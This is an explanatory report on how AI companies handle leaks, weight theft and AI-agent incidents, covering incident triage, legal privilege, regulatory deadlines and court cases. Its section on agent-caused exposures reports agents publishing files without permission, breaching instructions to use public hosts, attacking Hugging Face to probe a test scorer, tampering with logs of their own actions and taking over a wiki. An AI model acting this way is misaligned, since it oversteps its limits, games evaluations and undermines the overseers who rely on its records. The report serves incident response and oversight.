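Saying the exposure was not a breach is defensible if "breach" means a break-in, because Anthropic itself published the code. But that label is a poor guide to who should handle the case. The Pentagon's definition of a compromise does not require an intruder, and a company could likewise ask who received the material before asking whether the company was attacked.

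The exposed code gave security staff plenty to examine. It did not include the model's weights, but *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) cites a security professional who said that skilled readers could extract further internal information from it. Much of the code was for the "harness", the software that connects the model to other tools and supplies some of its guardrails. A competitor could study the harness to improve its own product. Paz was more concerned that the code might reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work, which could help sophisticated attackers. An engineer looking for a packaging mistake would not normally check each of those systems for weaknesses.

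The two March exposures also revealed more together than separately. Paz found in the code further evidence that Anthropic was preparing to launch a model internally named Capybara, which supported the account in the drafts. If the web team had handled one case and the release team the other, perhaps neither would have noticed the connection.

Paz thought the code was exposed because someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic said nobody had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, its safeguards failed to stop the release, which is arguably more worrying because a careful employee could repeat the mistake. Claude Code's source had already leaked in a similar way in February 2025. The release team knows most about what happened but has an interest in finding that one person made a slip, so after a second similar exposure, someone outside that team should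 lead the inquiry.

Anthropic tried to contain the copies by sending GitHub notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that copyright owners use to have material removed from websites. GitHub first reported processing notices against a network of about 8,100 repositories, where programmers store their projects. Anthropic later reduced the request to one repository and 96 copies of it, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, which reproduces a *PC Mag* article.

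Some of the notices covered copies of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that a developer known as Theo was among those affected, although his copy contained none of the leaked code. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it.

The company failed to check what it had already released. Government investigators make that check to avoid hunting for the source of a published fact, and here it would have kept the company from demanding the removal of code it had made public itself. Lawyers can draft a copyright notice, but an engineer who knows which repositories are public should approve the list of repositories it targets. The notices also had limited power to restore secrecy. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that the code spread on GitHub before Anthropic could notice the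 error and delete the original.

### Mythos through a supplier's system

By April, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 technology firms so that they could fix security holes before attackers found them. On 21 April, it said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to the model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Bloomberg had first reported that a small group in a private online forum was using the model. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026), an AFP report, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had used that access, among other means, to reach the model.

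No report suggested that the group had copied the weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access to the model by closing the accounts, whereas it could not take back what the Claude Code release had exposed. However, it could not recall the answers the users had already received. If the model had found them an unknown flaw in widely used software, the software's maker would need a warning. Investigators therefore had to find out what the group had asked the model, as well as how its members got in.

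The contractor's worker may have been allowed to use the system for work, but that permission did not extend to releasing the model to friends in a forum.

The label "unauthorized access" made the incident a matter for security staff, and Anthropic announced an investigation at once. Because the report also mentioned a vendor, the investigation involved a second organisation. Anthropic could examine its own records of model use, but had to rely on its contract to get the vendor's logs or question the vendor's staff. Some of the groundwork may already have existed. As of November 2025, Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models called for audits and documented compliance when those models run in other companies' systems, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices.

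Calling it a vendor problem could also narrow the inquiry too soon. Anthropic chose its suppliers and decided which models they could use. Investigators who looked only at the contractor's conduct would not establish whether so many people at suppliers needed access to a model the company considered too risky to sell.

Of Anthropic's three labels, only this one pointed directly to security, although this exposure was probably the easiest to stop. The labels for the March cases described how the mistake had happened and drew attention away from what outsiders had received. A company could avoid that by recording the cause and the exposed material separately on the first report, as the US Air Force does. It could then decide who takes the case based on the material, and who fixes the process based on the cause.

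### Exposures caused by an AI agent

The Pentagon categorises leaks on the assumption that a person caused them, through carelessness or on purpose. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, can also put files on the internet without any employee intending it. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unwanted behaviour by its models. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

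In one of the reported cases, a user asked an unreleased model for the names and identification numbers of lakes above a certain size. The model calculated the right answer, but the instructions required a citation from the web, so it uploaded a file to the internet without asking the user and cited it. In another case, agents working together on a task shared files with each other through public hosting sites, although their instructions restricted them to local files. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that this made the finished work available at public addresses. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the citation case to October 2025 and the shared files to April 2026.

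The file in the first case was a list of lakes, which was not secret, so investigators might have closed the case quickly if they had asked only whether the material needed protection. The upload still matters because an agent that publishes a harmless file to complete a task might do the same with a customer's contract. A company therefore needs to ask whether an agent's behaviour was dangerous, even when the exposed file was harmless.

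Security staff have reason to investigate because a file has left the company's control. They need network records, the file's public address, the hosting site's download count if there is one, and a list of any passwords or personal data in the file. They also need to know which other systems the agent could reach. With this evidence they can remove the file, change the passwords and tell anyone affected.

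Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, have a claim to the investigation because removing the file doesn't change the model that uploaded it. They need the exact instructions, the model version and the full transcript, including the model's written reasoning. They can then run the task a thousand times in a closed system and measure how often the upload recurs. Investigators have less freedom with a human suspect, who would have legal rights in an interview and might refuse to repeat the act.

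The remedy depends on what the model did, and the two accounts differ. IT-Online's summary says the model calculated the right answer and lacked only a citation, whereas The Indian Express says it could not find the information and tried to cheat. The first account would be a reason to check how OpenAI rewards citations in training, and the second would be a reason to check how the model behaves when it cannot complete a task. A security officer who only wanted the file offline could ignore the difference.

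Security staff and researchers can get in each other's way. Security staff may shut down the system and delete temporary files, including the only copy of a transcript. Researchers may want to leave the agent running to see what it does next, which is unacceptable if it can still publish files. The sensible order is to cut the agent's outside connections, copy everything, and then clean up.

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its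 own agents were responsible.

Security monitoring thus led OpenAI to the culprit, though late, but researchers needed the transcripts to explain the attack. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. They concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, as many people had assumed. This suggests that the test's design was a problem, as well as the network's security.

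OpenAI limited the outside analysis to 7–13 July, although its staff traced the activities that led to the attack back to May and its own report covered that longer period. An outside investigator would be more useful if they could follow the evidence back to its start.

The agents had also tried to alter the records of their own actions, so investigators cannot assume that a transcript is complete. On 29 September, OpenAI advised AI developers to keep transcripts in storage where nobody can edit them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Security staff would normally run such storage, and alignment researchers would be its main users.

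### What OpenAI's framework assigns

Under OpenAI's framework, any employee may report possible misalignment and ask the company to make it public, although technical staff make that decision, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Senior safety and alignment leaders determine whether a case needs further investigation. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

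- Cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, which have no fixed deadline and may require OpenAI to notify other organisations.

The Hugging Face attack would have gone on the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the cases that outsiders most need to hear about may be the ones with no deadline. OpenAI can issue a preliminary notice before an investigation ends, but it can also delay details for legal or security reasons, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. A fixed date for the preliminary notice would reduce the risk that a difficult case goes undisclosed indefinitely.

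The framework mainly governs investigation and publication. Containment presumably stays with the teams that carry out OpenAI's two incident response plans. An agent that uploads customer data could fall under both plans, and the company's published governance framework has no rule for choosing between them. An AI company could have one executive assign such cases, as the under secretary does at the Pentagon. Security would be the natural lead until the data is safe. Alignment researchers would receive the transcripts from the first hour and take over once the work turns to the model's behaviour.

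A 2026 case at OpenAI shows that how a company classifies an incident can decide whether outsiders hear of it. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

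The incident involved somebody else's website, even if the agents' behaviour was familiar to OpenAI. The "misalignment" label put the case among research findings, which the company had been publishing irregularly and often in batches. Under the new framework, investigators must consider whether an incident affected anyone outside the company. That is an improvement, provided they can use the answer to send a case to the security staff as well as to the people who write reports.

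Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI denied its lawyers had pressured anyone. Outsiders cannot tell what the lawyers and staff said to each other, partly because such conversations are often legally protected.

### When company lawyers ask the questions

Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential discussions with a lawyer out of court if they were held to get legal advice. When the client is a company, it is less obvious which employees' conversations count. The US Supreme Court addressed this in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had learned that a foreign subsidiary might have bribed officials, and its chief lawyer sent managers a questionnaire about the payments. When the tax authorities demanded the answers, the court held that the privilege covered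 them, even though many of the managers were not senior enough to direct the company's response.

The privilege belongs to the company, which can later waive it and give an employee's statements to the police. Company lawyers therefore begin an interview with an Upjohn warning. They tell the employee that they represent the company, not the employee, that the conversation is privileged, and that only the company can decide whether to reveal it. They usually also ask the employee to keep the discussion confidential. Under the SEC's rule, that request must include the exception for regulators.

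An Upjohn warning gives an employee less protection than a Kalkines warning gives a US official. A private company can generally dismiss an engineer who refuses to talk, and it can give her answers to prosecutors if she does talk. The Fifth Amendment protects her only in unusual cases, such as when prosecutors have in effect directed the company's interview.

Lawyers who omit the warning, or cannot prove they gave it, may also cause trouble for the company. In 2006, lawyers for the chip maker Broadcom interviewed its finance chief, William Ruehle, about the dating of stock options. Their firm had also represented him personally. A federal judge in California doubted that the lawyers had warned him adequately and barred prosecutors from using his statements. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2009, but only because Ruehle had known that the company would pass what he said to its auditors.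 A dated, written record of the warning would have avoided much of the argument.

Privilege protects what people tell the lawyer, but not the underlying facts. A court might not see the lawyer's notes of an interview with the engineer who packaged the Claude Code release, but it could ask the engineer what he did. Sending copies of server logs and agents' transcripts to the legal department does not make the originals privileged, because they exist whether or not a lawyer requests them.

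Companies sometimes put a lawyer in charge of the whole technical investigation, hoping to protect the final report from disclosure in a lawsuit. This failed for Capital One, an American bank that had data stolen in 2019. Its lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work. The bank also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons anyway.

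After a data theft in 2013, the retailer Target had one team investigate in the ordinary way and another help the company's lawyers prepare for lawsuits. In 2015, a federal court largely upheld Target's claim to keep the second team's work private.

Target's arrangement suits AI companies. Security staff and alignment researchers can establish what an agent exposed and why, and share their findings with each other and with outside researchers. Lawyers can separately assess whether the company must notify anyone, and can conduct the interviews that might lead to dismissal or a lawsuit. If every conversation about an incident had to go through a lawyer, the researchers might wait days for a transcript while other teams kept using the same model.

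## Taking an AI company's case to regulators, police and courts

After an exposure, a company's lawyers need to work out quickly which outside bodies the company must tell. A US intelligence agency refers its leaks to the Justice Department. An AI company, by contrast, may have to report to several regulators, each with its own rules on what must be reported and by when. American law does not generally require a company to tell the police when it is the victim of a theft. The company can also sue the person who took the material.

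### Reporting duties and deadlines

The table covers the main rules for a large AI developer that operates in the United States and the European Union.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Does theft of model weights count by itself? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; some kinds of deception by a model | No | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
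| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same incidents as in California | Apparently not | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not clearly | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying out of weights | Yes | 5 days from learning of it |
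| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Only if the weights could reveal personal data | 72 hours to the regulator, where feasible |
| California's data breach law | An outsider obtains certain unencrypted personal data about California residents | No | 30 days to tell the residents |
| SEC rule for companies listed in the United States | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges important to investors | Yes, if important enough | 4 business days after that judgement |

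The harm condition in the first row limits what a developer must report. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lists unauthorised access to a model's weights among its "critical safety incidents", but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, the access, modification or copying counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an intruder only copies a whole model and stores it on a disk, the developer has nothing to report under this heading.

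The act's definition of a catastrophic risk includes property damage above $1 billion, but a fall in the value of the developer's shares would not count as property damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

One argument for the condition is that it spares the state a report about every suspicious login. But the state may then hear about a theft only after somebody has used the stolen files to hurt people, when it is too late to recover them.

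Reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a shorter limit of 24 hours for an imminent public threat. Read literally, this limit doesn't cover the theft of a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the theft is not a critical safety incident until it has injured someone. A company that loses such a model should still call the authorities.

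The act is stricter about what a model does by itself. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A company might therefore have to report an AI agent that smuggled out its own weights, but not an employee who smuggled out the same weights.

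New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law firm Wiley identifies this as one of the main differences between the two states' laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a 2026 amendment limited the act to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A developer can probably write the report in 72 hours. The insurance publisher IRMI lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The amended act seems to keep California's harm condition, so developers would still not have to report a theft that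 caused no such harm.

European rules come closest to covering the theft itself. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. The voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, goes further. It gives them five days to submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which weights leave the company. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Office could therefore learn about a theft in San Francisco that California's regulators never hear about. A developer that hasn't signed the code only has to meet the act's vaguer deadline.

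The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts when the company becomes aware of it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only when the risk to people is high, but the existing rules seem still to apply. An AI company that processes chats for a business customer usually reports to the customer, who then has to tell the regulator. It is harder to decide whether a theft of model weights is a breach of personal data, because a model can sometimes repeat personal details from its training data. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so privacy lawyers need to ask what an outsider could extract from the stolen weights.

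A listed company's four business days to disclose an incident start only when it decides the incident is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC requires that decision "without unreasonable delay", but a company that doesn't want to disclose has an incentive to prolong its assessment. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure by 30 days at first, and longer in some cases, if disclosure would put national security or public safety at substantial risk.

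These deadlines start from different events, including discovery, awareness and a formal judgement. Whoever opens the case should write down the hour the company learned each important fact, because regulators may ask later.

### When staff or data are abroad

A company with a main office in the EU can usually deal with just the data protection authority in that office's country. A company without an EU office may have to notify the authority of every member state where affected people live. Britain has a separate regulator and its own 72-hour limit for reporting a breach. A reporting deadline can start running when an engineer in Dublin notices a breach, before the company's lawyers in San Francisco know about it.

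Local law also limits the internal search. European privacy and employment law restricts how an employer reads staff messages, and in Germany an elected works council may have a say in the use of monitoring software. An American security team that follows California rules when copying a Berlin engineer's mailbox could break German law and weaken the company's case against him.

Police face similar limits. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators can demand data from a US cloud company even if it keeps the data abroad. But they cannot search a flat in Berlin without the German authorities, and formal requests between governments often take months. Chinese law forbids anyone in China to give records stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval.

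The US law on trade secret theft covers conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen or permanent resident, or if an act that furthered the crime took place in the United States. Copying files from a server in Oregon to a laptop in Singapore would probably qualify, but US authorities would still need Singapore's cooperation to have the laptop's owner arrested there.

### Police or a civil suit

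Taking a trade secret can be both a crime and grounds for the company to sue. The law firm Beck Reed Riden writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the federal definition of a trade secret.

In a civil suit, the company chooses whom to sue and when to settle, and has to prove only that its account is more likely true than not. It can get an emergency order within days that tells the defendant to stop using the files and return them, but the order relies largely on the defendant's cooperation. A prosecutor needs stronger proof to convict, but can have agents search a home before the suspect knows about the investigation. The company cannot withdraw a criminal case if it later decides that it doesn't want the publicity.

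Suing is also difficult. In 2018, three engineers left the equipment maker Comet for a competitor, allegedly with thousands of confidential documents, and a jury later awarded Comet $40 million. An appeals court threw out the verdict in July 2026 because the judge had given the jury the wrong burden of proof, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict*. Under federal law, a company that sues must prove that outsiders could not readily have worked out the information by proper means. That should be easier for a model's weights than for a design, since nobody can calculate the exact weights by studying the model's answers.

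### OpenAI's 2023 intrusion

A hacker read OpenAI's internal forum in early 2023 but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, *The New York Times* reported in July 2024. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not announce the theft publicly, because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners. They also reportedly didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

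The first reason is a fair reason not to make an announcement, but the second is a weak reason not to call the FBI. A company has few ways to find out whom an anonymous hacker works for or might sell to, whereas the FBI can compare the intrusion with others. OpenAI's belief about the hacker may well have been right, but the company acted on it without the check that a referral would have provided. No arrest or charge over the intrusion seems to have become public.

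The newer rules might not have changed the decision. The hacker took no model weights and hurt nobody, and OpenAI was not a listed company. The rules most likely to have changed it are the EU code, if the theft of technical details counted as a serious breach, and the GDPR, if the forum revealed enough about European staff.

In October 2026, another apparent intrusion at OpenAI did lead to an arrest. Compton and Casiano (2026), in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*, report that the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers after it found a hidden recorder in a room used for highly confidential meetings. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". The accusation is unproven. The two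 cases also differ in ways that would affect any company's choice, because a device in a meeting room gives the police an object to examine and a short list of people who could have put it there.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files. They described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models, not model weights.

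Google missed those uploads at the time. According to the 2024 indictment, in December 2023 it noticed a later upload that Ding had made from China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google accepted this plausible explanation before it checked the older logs. Ding then downloaded the earlier files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December.

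On 29 December 2023, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, which still contained records of the first uploads, from 19 months earlier. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing. Google said it had referred the case quickly. If it had spent two more weeks finishing an internal report, Ding might have already been in China with his computer.

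A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a longer maximum sentence and requires proof that he meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August for lack of that proof. The judge looked for evidence of what Ding knew or intended while he was taking the files, between May 2022 and April 2023, according to a passage quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding did not apply to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government until later in 2023.

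On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. He must also pay Google nearly $190,000, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sentence came almost 30 months after the indictment, and the search in the first week of January was probably more useful to Google.

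### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, in civil court. Li sold about $7 million of his xAI shares and resigned three days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The company said that when it confronted him, he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's computer access law and committing fraud.

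The judge issued the emergency order five days later, on 2 September. At the hearing, Li's lawyer accepted that an order would be issued but warned that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself, since he also faced a criminal investigation. Other parts would have required access to devices that had already been seized, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). A defendant in Li's position can refuse to answer questions in the civil case, and judges often pause such a case until the criminal one ends. A company that wants both a civil and a criminal case may therefore get its emergency order quickly but wait a long time for testimony.

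As of November 2026, no final judgment or criminal charge against Li seems to have become public. No court has publicly tested his reported confession.

xAI separately sued OpenAI, which had hired Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and gave xAI three weeks to improve its claims. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she refused xAI's request for six months to investigate because it should have looked into the facts before suing. She dismissed the suit again on 15 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything. This time she did not let xAI amend its complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

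Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have faced a difficult trial. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises the question of how xAI could ever have proved that OpenAI used a stolen secret. A training method leaves few visible traces in the finished model. Someone who runs stolen weights unchanged may be easier to catch, because the owner can compare the two models' answers.

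### Whether to call the FBI early

The best reason to call the FBI early is that other companies may hold some of the evidence. If stolen files are on a rented server, the victim can only ask the hosting company to keep them. A letter from the FBI obliges the host to preserve its records for 90 days while agents apply for a warrant, and the FBI can extend that period. Calling early also lets agents search before the suspect deletes anything or leaves the country, as it did with Ding.

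Involving the FBI also has drawbacks. Agents may want to keep watching a suspect or a connection that the company would rather cut off. If an agent starts directing the company's interviews, they could become government questioning, which raises constitutional problems. Executives may worry that investigators will find the company's own security failures. The FBI may also decline the case after the company has waited a week for an answer.

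An innocent employee can suffer if the company names them before checking whether somebody stole their password. The company can reduce this risk by reporting the account and the transfer as facts and saying that it has not confirmed who was using the account.

These objections matter more for a leaked product plan, where a lawyer's letter may be enough. For stolen model weights, or an intrusion by an unknown person, the company should call law enforcement as soon as it has confirmed that the files left its systems. It can prepare a civil suit at the same time, but should ask the agents before filing, because the complaint will alert the defendant.

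### A transfer of 120 gigabytes

The example here is an invented AI company in San Francisco. Its shares trade on a US stock exchange, it has an office in Dublin, and it has signed the EU code. Its newest model takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB), stored as 100 files of 10 GB each. The company deletes its network logs after 30 days.

At 9:10 on Monday 1 March 2027, a security engineer sees that someone used the account of an employee on the training team to transfer 120 GB from the model's store to a rented server outside the company on Friday evening. She first stops the automatic deletion of logs. She then copies the existing logs, which go back to 30 January, to storage that her own team cannot edit, and adds the building's entry records.

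A colleague blocks all outgoing transfers from the store, which takes a minute and destroys nothing. The colleague also suspends copying rights for the whole training team, so the employee has no reason to think he is a suspect. An independent reviewer checks for signs of a protected disclosure, finds none, and approves a search limited to the account's activity in the store.

By the afternoon, the head of model development, who is the information owner, has begun sorting the case. The transfer equals 12% of the model's size, but the amount of data alone doesn't show whether it was part of an exact copy or a rough copy of the whole. If each weight takes up 16 bits, a copy with every weight rounded to 2 bits would need 1,000 × 2/16 = 125 GB. Such a copy would perform much worse than the original but might still run.

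**Tuesday 2 March.** The store's records show that the account opened only 12 of the 100 files, so it was not making a rounded copy, which would have required opening all of them. The model cannot produce an answer without the other 88. Nobody had approved the transfer for a partner or an outside tester.

The remaining worry is that there were other transfers before Friday's. At 120 GB a time, copying the whole model would take nine transfers. A thief who made one every Friday would have started eight weeks earlier, and the surviving logs would cover only the last four. The company checks the monthly totals on its network bills for December and January and finds no unexplained traffic.

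Model weights are at the top of the company's table of sensitive material, so security leads the case. The company's outside lawyer calls the FBI that morning. He reports the account, the files and the server's address, and says the company does not yet know who was using the account.

On **Wednesday 3 March**, the FBI sends its preservation letter to the hosting company and asks the AI company not to question the employee. The AI company agrees in writing to wait until Wednesday 10 March, provided nobody restores his access to the weights. Its lawyers draft a civil complaint in case the FBI decides not to act.

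**Thursday 4 March.** The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline passes at 9:10. The privacy lawyers have concluded that 12 unusable files are unlikely to put anyone's personal data at risk, so they make no report but record their reasons, as the regulation requires. The executives responsible for stock-market disclosure decide the theft is not material on the present facts. If they had decided it was material, the company would have had until Wednesday 10 March to disclose it publicly.

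**Friday 5 March.** The company sends the AI Office its first report under the EU code, a day before the five-day deadline. The code does not explicitly exempt a partial copy, and reporting an incomplete theft has little downside for the company. California and New York require no report, because nobody has been hurt. If someone later used the files to injure people, the company would have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York.

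On Tuesday 9 March, FBI agents search the server and the employee's home under warrants. The server holds the 12 files, and its records show no further downloads. The employee tells the agents that he wanted to try a compression method on his own computer. Prosecutors may decline the case, since trade secret theft requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner. The company can dismiss him without proving that intent. It can also seek a court order for the return of any other copies.

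### The same case on government time

The result would have been worse if the company had copied the timetable of an American agency. Ten working days for a first inquiry take about 14 calendar days, from 1 March to 15 March. The intelligence agencies' wait for the Justice Department adds up to 21 days, which brings the date to 5 April:

14 + 21 = 35 days

Ordinary deletion would have removed the log entries for Friday 26 February on 28 March, eight days before the wait ended, and even those from the morning of the discovery by 31 March.

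The agencies' rules work better than this calculation suggests, because an agency may examine and copy its own server logs from the first day, and prosecutors would receive its report on 15 March, not 5 April. But a company that adopted the two periods without that permission to examine and copy logs would lose the record of the transfer. Even if a company saved the logs on the first morning, the five-day European deadline would still have passed on 6 March, and the hosting company might have wiped the server when the rent ran out.

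A company can run its own inquiry while the FBI investigates, as long as the two agree on who speaks to the employee. No law requires the company to wait 21 days for prosecutors.

### If there is a foreign buyer

Suppose that on Monday the approved search also turns up a note that the employee left in the store on 20 February. In it, he records a foreign firm's offer to pay for the model.

The company calls the FBI that morning, before it knows which files left, and asks for agents who deal with foreign intelligence as well as computer crime. The 12% now looks like a first delivery, and the buyer will want the other 880 GB. Agents may ask the company to let the employee continue so they can identify the people behind the firm. The company can let him keep his desk and email but should not let any more real weights out.

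The company sets the civil complaint aside because filing it would warn the buyer, and because an American court has little power over a foreign firm with no property or staff in the United States. If the company also does classified government work, contractor rules require it to report possible espionage to the FBI promptly and in writing.

The note's date could matter a great deal at trial because the note shows what the employee had in mind six days before the transfer. Judge Chhabria found that kind of evidence missing in Ding's case. The note does not prove espionage, because a private firm is not a government, but prosecutors could still charge the employee with ordinary trade secret theft.

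The decision about stock-market disclosure also changes. Investors are more likely to care about a theft when someone is paying for the stolen information, so the executives may decide on Thursday that it is material. The company could then ask the Justice Department for permission to delay disclosure on national security grounds. The report to the AI Office is still due by Saturday, and the company should first discuss with the agents how much to include.

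The US government can also act against a buyer it cannot arrest. On 19 October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four other Chinese firms, including the start-up investor MiraclePlus. It used a law from early 2023 on the theft of American trade secrets. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the measures may include freezing the firms' US assets. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan and says it received no warning, and China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious. The department acted two months after the judge threw out the espionage counts, so it did not need a conviction on them. Sanctions might make other firms more wary of buying the rest of the files, though they would not get the 12 files back.
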